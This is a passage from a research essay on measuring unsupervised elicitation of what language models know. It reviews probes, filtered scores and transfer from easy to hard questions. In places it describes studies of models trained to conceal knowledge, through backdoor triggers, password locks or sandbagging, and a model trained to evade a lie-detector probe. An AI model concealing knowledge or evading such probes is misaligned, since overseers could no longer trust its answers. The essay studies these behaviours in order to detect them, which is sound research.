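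*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures. Contrast-consistent search separated the items by subject. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This resembles the invented pool above, where a consistent pattern spread to statements the model couldn't judge.

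The design of the label-free methods makes this kind of overconfidence likely. The formula for contrast-consistent search gives a penalty of 0.25 for an undecided answer and 0.01 for a confident one, whether or not the model knows the answer. Internal coherence maximization can assign only the labels "true" and "false". The supervised methods in the experiment had an advantage because their training data gave political claims a target of 0.5 or the label "indeterminate". The supervised probe then produced the desired pattern of scores.

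The political claims are an imperfect substitute for hard factual questions, because a value judgement has no correct answer, while a frontier research question may have one that the model doesn't know. They also look very different from solutions to mathematics problems, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. A supervised probe could have given the claims intermediate scores just by detecting the change of subject. Mixing easy mathematics problems with ones too hard for the model would test more directly whether a method can signal that the model doesn't know an answer.

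In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) used items that look more like ordinary facts. They mixed real statements with statements of the same form about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes, which can only choose between true and false, often labelled the invented statements as one or the other with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a probe with a third category, "neither", and concluded from tests on 16 models that the activations contain a separate signal for such statements.

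This suggests that a model's activations may indicate that it lacks an answer even when a true-or-false probe has no output for that case. However, the new probe is not label-free, because it learned the third category from labelled examples. The invented statements may also be easy to recognize by their unfamiliar names, whereas a hard research question can use only familiar terms, and the model may strongly favor a wrong answer to it.

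If the training pool and test set are both filtered, an evaluator can't tell whether a method shows when the model doesn't know an answer. Suppose two methods each get 90% of the kept questions right, and a developer applies both to 100 yes-no target questions, of which the model knows 30. One method gives intermediate scores to the other 70, so the developer knows to look for those answers elsewhere. The other method guesses on those 70 and reports every answer with high confidence. It gets 62 of the 100 questions right on average, but the developer can't tell which ones.

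## Whether success on easier questions carries over to harder ones

The estimate of 62 correct answers to 100 target questions depends on the method bringing out 90% of the answers the model knows, as it did on the kept questions. If it brought out only 60% of the 30 known answers, it would get 18 of those right and about 35 of the other 70 by guessing, for a total of about 53. A developer who has only a filtered score can't tell which of these rates to expect.

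### The transfer assumption

A developer who uses a filtered score as a forecast has to assume that, among the questions a model knows, a label-free method works as well on hard ones as on easy ones. The filtered score doesn't test this assumption. Suppose nine-tenths of the kept questions are easy, and the method gets 93% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its filtered score is about 90%, the same as that of a method that gets 90% of each group right.

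Testing the assumption that success carries over to harder questions requires questions that vary in difficulty but whose answers the model knows. A success rate that stays level as the questions get harder supports the assumption up to the hardest questions tested, while a rate that falls shows the assumption is wrong. A fall in ordinary accuracy is only weak evidence against the assumption, because the model may know fewer of the hard answers.

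What the method requires also depends on how the developer uses it. If they train a probe on easy unlabelled questions and apply it to the target questions, what the probe learned has to carry over. If they run the method directly on the target questions, truth has to be prominent among those questions too. Most of the available experiments take the first approach, though most of those use correct labels for the easy questions.

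### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

The experiment that comes closest to testing the transfer assumption is old and used small models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital.

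The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset's questions "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". They measured difficulty by the city's population for geography questions, by the number of reader ratings for book questions, and by the size of the numbers for arithmetic. For three datasets of text questions, they used the average loss of a family of language models on the correct answer.

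The main test trained probes on easy questions with Alice prompts and applied them to hard questions with Bob prompts. This imitates a model that answers truthfully where people can check it and untruthfully where they can't. The models had the information in the hard cases, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

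The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 when judged against the truth, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions, a logistic regression on pairs of contradictory statements, reached 0.79 and so recovered 75% of the gap. The two label-free probes did less well:

| Probe | Gap recovered, trained on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered, trained on all questions with both names |
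|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on statement pairs (supervised) | 75% | not reported |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| Direction in which the activations vary most | 54% | 36% |

For contrast-consistent search, 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 and 15% to about 0.58. Mallen and colleagues conclude that being unsupervised did not directly help these methods, since training on questions that nobody could label made them worse.

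The larger training set added Bob's prompts as well as hard questions, so the fall from 54% to 15% may not be due to the hard questions alone. In Bob's prompts the model is about to give a wrong answer, and "Bob would say yes" flips between a statement and its negation just as truth does. The probe could therefore have found Bob's answers instead of the truth.

Another result suggests that Bob's prompts caused most of the loss in performance. Contrast-consistent search recovered 66% of the gap when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, with every difficulty included in both sets. Training can evidently include hard questions and still give a decent result, as long as the model answers them truthfully. The wording of the prompt also mattered. For Mistral 7B, the researchers tried varied prompts that all ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The probe based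 on variation then recovered 67% of the gap when trained on everything and 64% when trained on Alice's easy questions, so the penalty nearly disappeared. For contrast-consistent search, the penalty shrank from 67% against 23% with the original prompt to 52% against 39%.

We can also estimate the effect of difficulty alone. The best supervised probe recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's across all difficulties, compared with 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. For contrast-consistent search, the figures were 66% and 54%. Going from easy to hard therefore reduced the share of the gap recovered by about 12 to 14 percentage points, a moderate loss that counts against the strict form of the transfer assumption.

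One finding supports using scores on easy questions at least to choose between label-free probes. Across models and layers, a label-free probe's AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. The prediction was much less reliable for supervised probes, because some that did well on easy questions had learned to track what the model would say. But even when easy questions rank the label-free probes correctly, a probe's score may be different on hard ones, and these probes had low scores even on the easy questions.

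Some measures of difficulty were weak. City population barely predicted how well the models did, so the "hard" geography questions may not have been hard for them. The researchers had to leave one dataset, which asked whether a city had more than 30,000 inhabitants, out of this comparison because its easy quarter consisted of the largest cities, where every answer was yes. Fine-tuning the models on correct answers for Alice may also have made truth more prominent in them than it is in an ordinary model.

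### When the floor and the ceiling nearly meet

Two of the datasets had strange results that the averages above don't show. For questions about regional capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. The basic logistic regression recovered −93% of this gap. Since the gap was only 0.04, that is still an AUROC of about 0.85, which most people would consider good. Contrast-consistent search recovered −668%, or an AUROC of roughly 0.62.

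For questions about authors, the floor and the ceiling both round to 0.64. One supervised probe recovered 538% of the gap between them and contrast-consistent search recovered −1,459%, but the gap is so small that these percentages are almost useless for judging the probes.

This happens because the gap recovered is calculated by dividing by g, the distance between floor and ceiling, so an error of e in a method's AUROC changes the result by e/g. An error of 0.01 changes it by 3 percentage points when the gap is 0.34, by 25 points when it is 0.04, and by 200 points when it is 0.005. Errors in the floor and ceiling add to this.

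Mallen and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging the AUROCs over datasets before dividing. Suppose a probe scores 0.20 above the floor on a dataset with a gap of 0.30, and 0.05 below the floor on another with a gap of 0.01. The separate ratios are 67% and −500%, and their mean is −217%. Averaging first gives 0.15/0.31, or 48%. This figure is much more stable, but it mostly reflects the datasets with wide gaps.

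If the floor is above the ceiling, the ratio can be high even when the method does badly. With a floor of 0.62, a ceiling of 0.60 and a method score of 0.58, the formula gives 200%, although the method scores below both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases.

This instability is a particular problem when studying difficulty. On very hard questions, a bare prompt and a supervised reference may both score close to chance, which narrows the gap between them. These are also the questions on which a developer most wants to know how much of the gap a method recovers. Researchers who compare easy and hard questions should report the floor, the ceiling and the method's own score at each level of difficulty.

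### The evidence that easy training questions are enough

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, make the best-known case for optimism. They gave a model either easy or hard questions with correct labels and tested it on hard questions only. Their measure has the same form as the performance gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

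Here "easy" is the model's accuracy on the hard test questions after training on easy questions, "hard" is its accuracy on them after training on hard questions, and "unsupervised" is its accuracy when prompted without examples. A value of 100% means that training on easy questions worked as well as training on hard ones.

They used seven measures of hardness. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how hard the question was for smaller language models. In the main experiments, the prompt for Llama 2 70B contained eight or ten worked examples. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published margins of error.

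| Test questions | Easy training questions | Hard questions | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| School science (ARC) | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| School science (ARC) | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
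| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

The estimates are all high, but only the school-science results are precise. The interval for general knowledge includes zero, so that result alone doesn't rule out that easy examples had no effect. The general-knowledge result is based on 427 hard questions, and the mathematics result on 333.

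Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, almost regardless of difficulty. If so, this is close to what the transfer assumption requires. A more modest explanation is that the examples only show the model what form an answer should take. To check this, they also tried trivially simple examples in the correct format. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on how difficult the examples were, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Format may still matter a great deal in mathematics. Across all difficulties, Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of the grade-school problems without examples and 56.2% with eight, and some of that increase probably comes from seeing how to set out a solution.

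People also label easy questions more accurately. In one experiment, researchers trained a probe on either easy or hard questions and mislabeled the hard ones twice as often. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on college-level questions than training on the hard ones.

More recent work on reinforcement learning has produced similar results. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained small models on competition mathematics, using either all five difficulty levels or only the three easiest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of the level 4 problems after the easier training and 24.9% after training on all five levels. At level 5, the figures were 14.9% and 12.5%. The study attributes the difference to problems the model can't solve, which give it nothing to learn from and make training less stable.

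### The evidence that transfer fades with distance

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reach a less hopeful conclusion after defining difficulty by what language models get wrong. They used item response theory, a family of statistical methods that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. In the version they chose, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

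1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θⱼ is the ability of the model and βᵢ the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is 2 units above the question's difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 units below, 12%. The estimation looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed answers.

Kordi and colleagues used models' answers from a public leaderboard to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. They then split each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. The order hardly depended on which models they included. Rankings from a random quarter of the models correlated with the full ranking at 0.998 or higher, and newer models not used in the ranking also did worse on the harder groups.

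This order had little to do with human measures of difficulty. The highest correlations were 0.56, with answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, with the number of steps in grade-school mathematics. Most others were close to zero, and some were negative. For example, the hardest group included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving, while the easiest included an eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river.

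The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and compared their accuracy on the other nine groups with their accuracy before fine-tuning. Transfer weakened as the groups got further apart. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the scale. On groups far from the training group, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On grade-school mathematics, transfer was moderate in the Qwen models and almost absent in the Llama models.

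Hase and colleagues had found a milder version of the same pattern. When they tested Llama 2 70B on college science and mathematics, high school examples recovered 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74%, and third-grade examples 57%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied difficulty while keeping the necessary facts the same. All their factual statements were about which country a city is in. The simplest named one city, while the harder ones included the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A model that knows where the cities are has the facts for both kinds, but the harder kind also requires counting.

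In experiments with supervised probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about single cities also worked on negated statements and on statements that joined two cities with "and". It did poorly on counts over longer lists. Training on counts over two cities didn't help much, because the model can work those out by checking each city in turn. On lists of five cities, the probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57, whereas a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The two-city probe's improvement over chance (0.5) was therefore about 22% of the five-city probe's.

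The probe trained on easier statements clearly failed to transfer, since it missed information that was in the model's activations. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could have stated the answers. The harder statements were also longer, which may have made the probe less accurate.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different gaps in difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly compared one broad band of easy questions with one broad band of hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues used ten narrower groups and could compare the easiest and hardest questions in each dataset. Both found that transfer weakens as the gap grows. A filtered score is therefore better evidence about questions slightly harder than the kept ones than about much harder ones.

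The definition of difficulty probably matters even more. Under item response theory, hard questions are the ones most models get wrong. Many of these must be questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and training on easy questions wouldn't supply it. The transfer assumption covers only questions the model knows, so it doesn't apply to them. A college-level question, by contrast, may be hard for people to label but easy for a model trained on the textbook. The results from Kordi and colleagues are therefore better evidence about overall accuracy on hard questions than about elicitation. Those from Hase and colleagues are closer to the case that interests a developer, in which people can't label a question but the model knows the answer.

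The two studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues started from a pretrained model that had not learned to follow instructions, so a few examples could help it a lot. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, which left less to gain. They reported changes in accuracy, but not the ceiling that models reach when trained and tested on the same group of questions. On the school-science questions, training on any group changed accuracy very little, which could mean that nothing transferred or that the models had nothing left to gain. On competition mathematics, fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, until the researchers replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written.

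Transfer also depends on the type of task. In the experiment with cities, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, judged simple statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96 but did much worse on sums with two operations. This suggests that probes may transfer better to target questions that only ask for an obscure fact than to those that take a long chain of reasoning.

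The training method can also change the result. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler instances of its tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Reinforcement learning helped most on the harder instances, and every other method helped except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

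The best difficulty for training also depends on the number of examples. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides a fine-tuned model's error on new questions into two parts. The first comes from learning from a limited sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and grows with the distance training moves the model from its pretrained state, which tends to be larger for hard examples. The second comes from the mismatch between the training and test questions, and more examples of the same kind don't reduce it. Easier questions are better when there are few examples, because the sampling error dominates. As the number grows, the mismatch comes to dominate and harder questions become better. This fits the success of prompts with eight or ten easy examples, but it explains only part of the disagreement,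 because the fine-tuning groups in the other study were often small too, with as few as about 76 questions.

### From supervised training to label-free methods

Apart from the label-free probes on the Alice and Bob models, all these results come from training with correct labels. The labels on easy questions determine which feature the model or probe learns to use, and the experiment tests whether that feature still works on hard questions. Without labels, a method run on the target questions themselves picks up whatever feature is most prominent there, which may not be truth even if the method succeeded on easy questions. Good supervised transfer shows that the same feature marks true answers at both levels of difficulty, which a label-free method also needs, but it doesn't show that such a method would find that feature.

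A developer could reduce this problem by training on easy questions and then applying the result, unchanged, to hard ones. Contrast-consistent search trained this way recovered 54% of the gap on the Alice and Bob models. But this approach gives up the main attraction of label-free elicitation, which is learning directly from questions nobody can label. A developer who trains only on easy questions might as well use the labels, and supervised probes did better on those models. Even supervised probes aren't dependable, since Canavan and colleagues found that those trained on easy questions also failed some of their tests.

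The hard questions in these experiments also have known answers, because the researchers needed them for scoring. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions, and that they couldn't check whether the test questions were in the models' training data. If a college exam was in the training data with its answers, a model only has to recall answers that a student would find hard to work out. The answer to an unsolved question isn't in the training data, so the model has to derive it from other information. That is more like counting the cities in a list than naming the country a city is in, and the supervised probes transferred worst on the counting task.

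## Ways to test elicitation without discarding the hard questions

Evaluators can learn more about hard questions from their existing test sets. The filter already requires the supervised reference to answer every question, and running the label-free method on all of them usually takes little extra compute. Together, the two sets of answers contain much more information than a filtered score. Other tests establish what a model knows without a supervised reference, or use questions that nobody has answered yet.

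### Publishing the results for every question

The simplest remedy is a table that counts how often the reference and the label-free method were right or wrong on the same question. For the earlier example with 1,000 questions and a filtered score of 85%, it looks like this:

| | Label-free method right | Label-free method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right (kept) | 595 | 105 |
| Reference wrong (discarded) | 180 | 120 |

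A reader can calculate the retention rate (70%), the filtered score (85%) and the full score (77.5%) from these four numbers. The filtered score alone would give only wide bounds on the full score.

The 105 questions that only the reference got right are the candidates for elicitation failure, although the reference will have guessed some of them. The label-free method alone got 180 of the 300 discarded questions right. If these are yes-no questions, blind guessing would get about 150 right, with a standard error of about 9, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The model may know some of the discarded answers, or the reference may answer "true" too often and the method "false" too often. In the second case, most of the discarded statements would be false, and the method would do well on them even if it elicited no knowledge. Separate tables for true and false statements would show which explanation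 is right.

A table from one run treats each result as fixed, but repeat tests on trivia have shown that a question can pass a knowledge check once and fail it the next time. The problem persists in much stronger models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 questions in no more than 3 of its 20 attempts. Whether such a question counts as known depends almost entirely on the filtering rule. A question that a model solves 15% of the time has a 15% chance of passing a filter based on one answer, a 6% chance of passing a majority of three, and a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 20 attempts.

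Evaluators should rerun the reference on all the questions with different labelled examples, because the model got some of the discarded questions wrong through bad luck. They can use some runs to choose the questions and the others to measure the ceiling. New runs don't correct for a lucky guess that the model repeats every time.

### Defining "known" with a different prompt or model

Using a different prompt to decide what the model knows can catch some repeated guesses. If the label-free method judges true-or-false statements, the evaluator could test the model's knowledge with open questions about the same facts, such as who wrote a book. A bias towards answering "true" doesn't help on an open question, so it no longer raises the retention rate and the filtered score together. However, the evaluator loses facts that the model can recognize but not produce.

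Selecting questions with a different model separates the selection more thoroughly from the model being tested, but "known" then means known to that other model. Which questions count as known can change quickly. In the first round of tests in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the models left 41 of the 100 questions unsolved. In September 2026, newer models left only 4 unsolved. An evaluator who had used the first group of models to pick answerable questions would have discarded dozens that the newer models could answer.

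### Tightening the filter in steps

An evaluator can also tighten the filter in steps and plot the label-free method's score at each step. If lucky guesses are lowering the score, it should rise as the filter removes more of them.

But a stricter filter also keeps easier questions. The table compares two earlier examples, each with 1,000 questions. In the first, the model knows the answers to half of the yes-no questions and guesses the rest. The second has easy, medium and hard questions. In both, repeated answers from the reference are independent.

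| Rule for keeping a question | Kept, case with guesses | Score | Kept, case with difficulty levels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 750 | 76.7% | 810 | 80.2% |
| Three answers, all correct | 562 | 85.6% | 589 | 85.2% |
| Five answers, all correct | 516 | 88.8% | 468 | 88.3% |

The scores rise in nearly the same way in both cases, but for different reasons. In the first, they approach 90%, the method's success rate on known questions. In the second, they rise because the share of easy questions among those kept grows from 59% to 83%, while the scores at the three difficulty levels stay at 93%, 68% and 50%. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by also reporting the score at each level.

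A flat line is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that the kept questions include few lucky guesses or that the reference repeats the same guesses each time.

Breaking down the results by difficulty works best if the evaluator sets the levels before seeing any answers and reports the method's accuracy at each level on all the questions as well as on the kept ones. Without both figures, the effect of selection within each level stays hidden. The hardest level often has few kept questions, so its score is imprecise. With 20 kept questions and a score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

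### Reweighting the kept questions towards the target

The target questions have no trustworthy labels, but a developer can still read them and sort them by topic or type. If the kept questions have a different mix, the developer can reweight them to match. Let qₜ be the share of target questions of type t and Fₜ the method's accuracy on the kept questions of that type. The reweighted score is

q₁F₁ + q₂F₂ + … + qₙFₙ

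Suppose an evaluator keeps 60 questions about familiar facts and 40 about unfamiliar ones, and the method answers 95% of the familiar questions and 70% of the unfamiliar ones correctly. The filtered score is 85%. If only 20% of the target questions are about familiar facts, the reweighted score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%.

Now suppose that 10% of the target questions are about familiar facts, 40% are about unfamiliar facts, and half are about findings on which published papers disagree. The reference failed on every test question about disputed findings, so the filter removed them all. Familiar and unfamiliar facts contribute 0.1 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 37.5 percentage points. Disputed findings could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the method's accuracy on the target could be anywhere between 37.5% and 87.5%. Statistical software may drop the empty type and rescale the other weights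 to add up to 1. This gives 75% again, but that figure covers only half of the target questions.

A type with very few surviving questions is almost as bad. If two questions about disputed findings had passed, each would carry a quarter of the total weight, and one wrong answer would lower the estimate by 25 points. The surviving questions may also be the easiest or most familiar of their type, which weighting does not correct. This is probably why Pan and Pan's reweighting by the number of operations removed at most about a third of the shift.

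### Gap recovered or filtered score

An evaluator could leave all the questions in and report the performance gap recovered instead. The two measures can disagree sharply. In this invented example with 100 yes-no questions, a bare prompt scores 60% and the supervised reference 80%:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 80 questions the reference got right | 76 | 60 |
| Right, of the 20 questions the reference got wrong | 0 | 16 |
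| Full score | 76% | 76% |
| Performance gap recovered | 80% | 80% |
| Filtered score | 95% | 75% |

Method A gives nearly all the same answers as the reference, including all of its mistakes. Method B gets a quarter of the reference's correct answers wrong, but correctly answers 16 questions that the reference got wrong. The gap recovered is the same for both methods because it counts every correct answer equally, whether or not the reference also got it right. A developer who relied on it could overlook 20 errors that method B might have avoided. The filtered score includes those errors but leaves out the 16 questions that only method B answered correctly.

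The filtered score relies on the assumption that a correct answer from the reference shows knowledge. It is most misleading when there are many lucky guesses, when the reference's labels contain errors, or when the filter removes most of the questions that resemble the target. The gap recovered requires no decision about individual questions, but it is valid only if the ceiling measures what the model knows and the floor is well below it. It is misleading when the reference has too few labels to draw out the model's knowledge, or so many that it learns new answers from them, and it is unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. Both measures depend on a good reference, so a paper that uses either one still needs to publish the four-way table.

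Canavan and colleagues compared their methods with supervised ceilings and retained the questions that the ceiling got wrong. But they kept one correct and one incorrect model-written solution for each mathematics problem, which presumably excluded problems that the models had always or never solved. They recommend testing on datasets built around the difficulties of the intended use, and warn that real tasks may contain unforeseen difficulties.

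### Questions that people can't judge but records can settle

Some questions are hard for people even though they have reliable answers. Wen and colleagues chose guessing a blogger's gender as a task for this reason. The correct labels come from information about the bloggers, so nobody has to judge the text. Five annotators labelled 100 of the test posts and got 60% right, while internal coherence maximization reached about 80%.

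The researchers used the whole test set and showed that a label-free method can outperform the people who would otherwise have supplied the labels. But the task was hard only for people, and the small gap that Shrivastava and colleagues measured between floor and ceiling suggests that the model needed little help to use what it knew.

### Censored models

Another way to establish that a model knows something is to study one whose developers trained it to withhold some of what it knows. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese-developed models that often refuse to answer questions about politically sensitive topics or give false answers. The models occasionally answer these questions correctly, which indicates that they have the information.

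The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. GPT-4.1 scored every answer, giving 0 for false claims, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. From the 960 questions, the researchers chose the 100 with the lowest average scores, with at least 2 and at most 10 test questions from each topic. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.

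This also selects questions, but in the opposite direction from the filter, because it discards those on which the model succeeds without help. That leaves more room for improvement, so a method's average gain is probably larger on the 90 questions than it would be on all 960.

The scoring rule also favours questions that draw false answers over those that draw refusals. Five refusals average 50, four false answers and a correct one average 20, and five false answers average 0. Questions that drew only false answers therefore come first, although they offer the least direct evidence that the model knows the answer. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred a mixture of true and false answers to constant refusals, because removing refusals alone would have made the test too easy.

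Questions chosen for their low scores on only five answers also tend to score higher on new answers, because of regression toward the mean. To avoid mistaking this for progress, the researchers generated ten new answers to each question for the baseline.

Those new answers are better evidence of knowledge than the selection itself. The researchers had compiled more than 1,500 facts relevant to the 90 questions, using answers from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics. Most of these facts were in Qwen3-32B, since it stated 69% of them correctly more often than it contradicted them over ten answers without reasoning. It contradicted another 22% more often than it stated them correctly, and never mentioned the remaining 9%.

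Results were harder to interpret for a second model, with 8 billion parameters, that was not used to choose the questions. It stated only 26% of the facts correctly. Casademunt and colleagues say this could reflect heavier censorship or lower ability, which is the ambiguity between elicitation failure and missing knowledge that the test was meant to avoid. But one of their methods raised the share to 73% without using any material on the censored topics, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the shortfall.

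The test still covers a narrow kind of hard question. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the best-known aspects of each topic, so the facts are probably familiar to the model, which has learned to hide them. A frontier research question may instead depend on a fact that appeared only once in the model's training data, or on an inference the model has never made.

### Recognition of the right answer in the activations

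*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger physical reaction to it. Dingeto shows a model a multiple-choice question and looks for the option that its activations mark as correct, whatever answer the model gives.

The procedure starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each one, Dingeto records the activations at the last token of every option and calculates

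activation for the correct option − average activation for the wrong options

Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction. For a new question, the option furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognizes. A direction fitted on only ten questions picked out the concealed answer 82% of the time.

Dingeto tested the method on models that had learned to hide what they know, and on one that had lost its knowledge of hazardous subjects through a procedure called unlearning. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25.

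| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Right answer recognized, known questions | Right answer recognized, unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Locked with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Altered by training that disrupts its internal processing | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Knowledge removed by unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

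Before unlearning, the figure in the last row was 0.85. Recognition survived most forms of concealment but almost disappeared when the knowledge was removed. Dingeto doesn't claim that the removal was permanent, because other researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge with light fine-tuning. A weak signal could also mean that the model never had the knowledge. When Dingeto trained a model to evade the method, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions.

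A question counted as known only if the unmodified model answered it correctly with the options in every rotated order. With four options, a blind guesser would pass one question in 256, and a model that always chose the first option would never pass. This strict filter almost eliminates lucky guesses, but the figures between 0.85 and 0.93 therefore apply only to questions the model knew firmly. Questions it knew less firmly went into the unknown group, which may partly explain why recognition there was somewhat above chance. Dingeto acknowledges that the rule affected the results for detecting concealment.

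In a version for open questions, Dingeto tested an unmodified model only on questions for which the model's sampled answers included both a correct and a wrong one. Recognition was 0.71, against 0.42 for chance. This filter excluded questions that the model never answered correctly, where an independent sign of knowledge would be most useful.

An evaluator could still apply the method to the questions discarded because a supervised reference gets them wrong. If the method picked the right option on 60% of these four-option questions, the filter would be removing some that the model knows. A result near the chance rate of 25% would be harder to interpret, because a direction fitted on questions the model knows well may miss weaker knowledge.

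### Questions whose answers arrive later

All the tests so far need answers that somebody already has. A developer could instead run a label-free method on unsettled questions, record its answers and check them once the questions are settled. A question can then enter the test without any reference having to answer it correctly, and the model can't have seen the answer in training.

Forecasting researchers have experience with such tests, but instead of waiting, they often take old questions that have since been settled and ask a model to answer as if it were still in the past. This shortcut spoils the tests because it can give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the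 answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026.

One study found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers because they had been settled early. It proposes using only questions for which every possible outcome can be checked by the time of the test. This works for an election with a fixed date but not for a mathematical conjecture, which has no deadline. A wrong forecast is also weak evidence of elicitation failure, since the model may have lacked the information to settle the question.

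An evaluator could compare label-free methods without waiting for answers by using questions that researchers have solved but not yet published. According to Nature, ten mathematicians each supplied one such question of their own for a test called First Proof. No model could have read the answers, but ten questions are too few to detect any but large differences between methods.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that had no known answer. The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and used age, views and votes to reduce them to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that were unclear or looked too easy, including those for which GPT-4o's attempted answer seemed more than 40% likely to be right. Human reviewers chose 500 of the remaining 7,685. Because this selection discards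 questions a model can apparently answer, it produces a very different test set from the filter.

Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they had language models check the answers before people did. At least one model's answer passed for 144 of the 500 questions. People then checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10, six of them in mathematics. The true success rate among the 144 is probably higher than 10 in 91, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones and so were overrepresented among the answers checked.

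The automatic check is too unreliable to replace people. On exam questions with known answers, one version approved only about a third of the correct answers, and more than two thirds of the answers it approved were wrong. The check's ranking of models also changed unpredictably between versions, so a developer couldn't safely use the check to choose between label-free methods.

In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still listed only 10 solved questions. GPT-5's answers had passed the automatic check on 88 questions, more than any other model's, but people had confirmed none of them, possibly because nobody had checked. The page listed no model released in 2026, so we can't use its count to judge current models.

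### Which open questions get settled first

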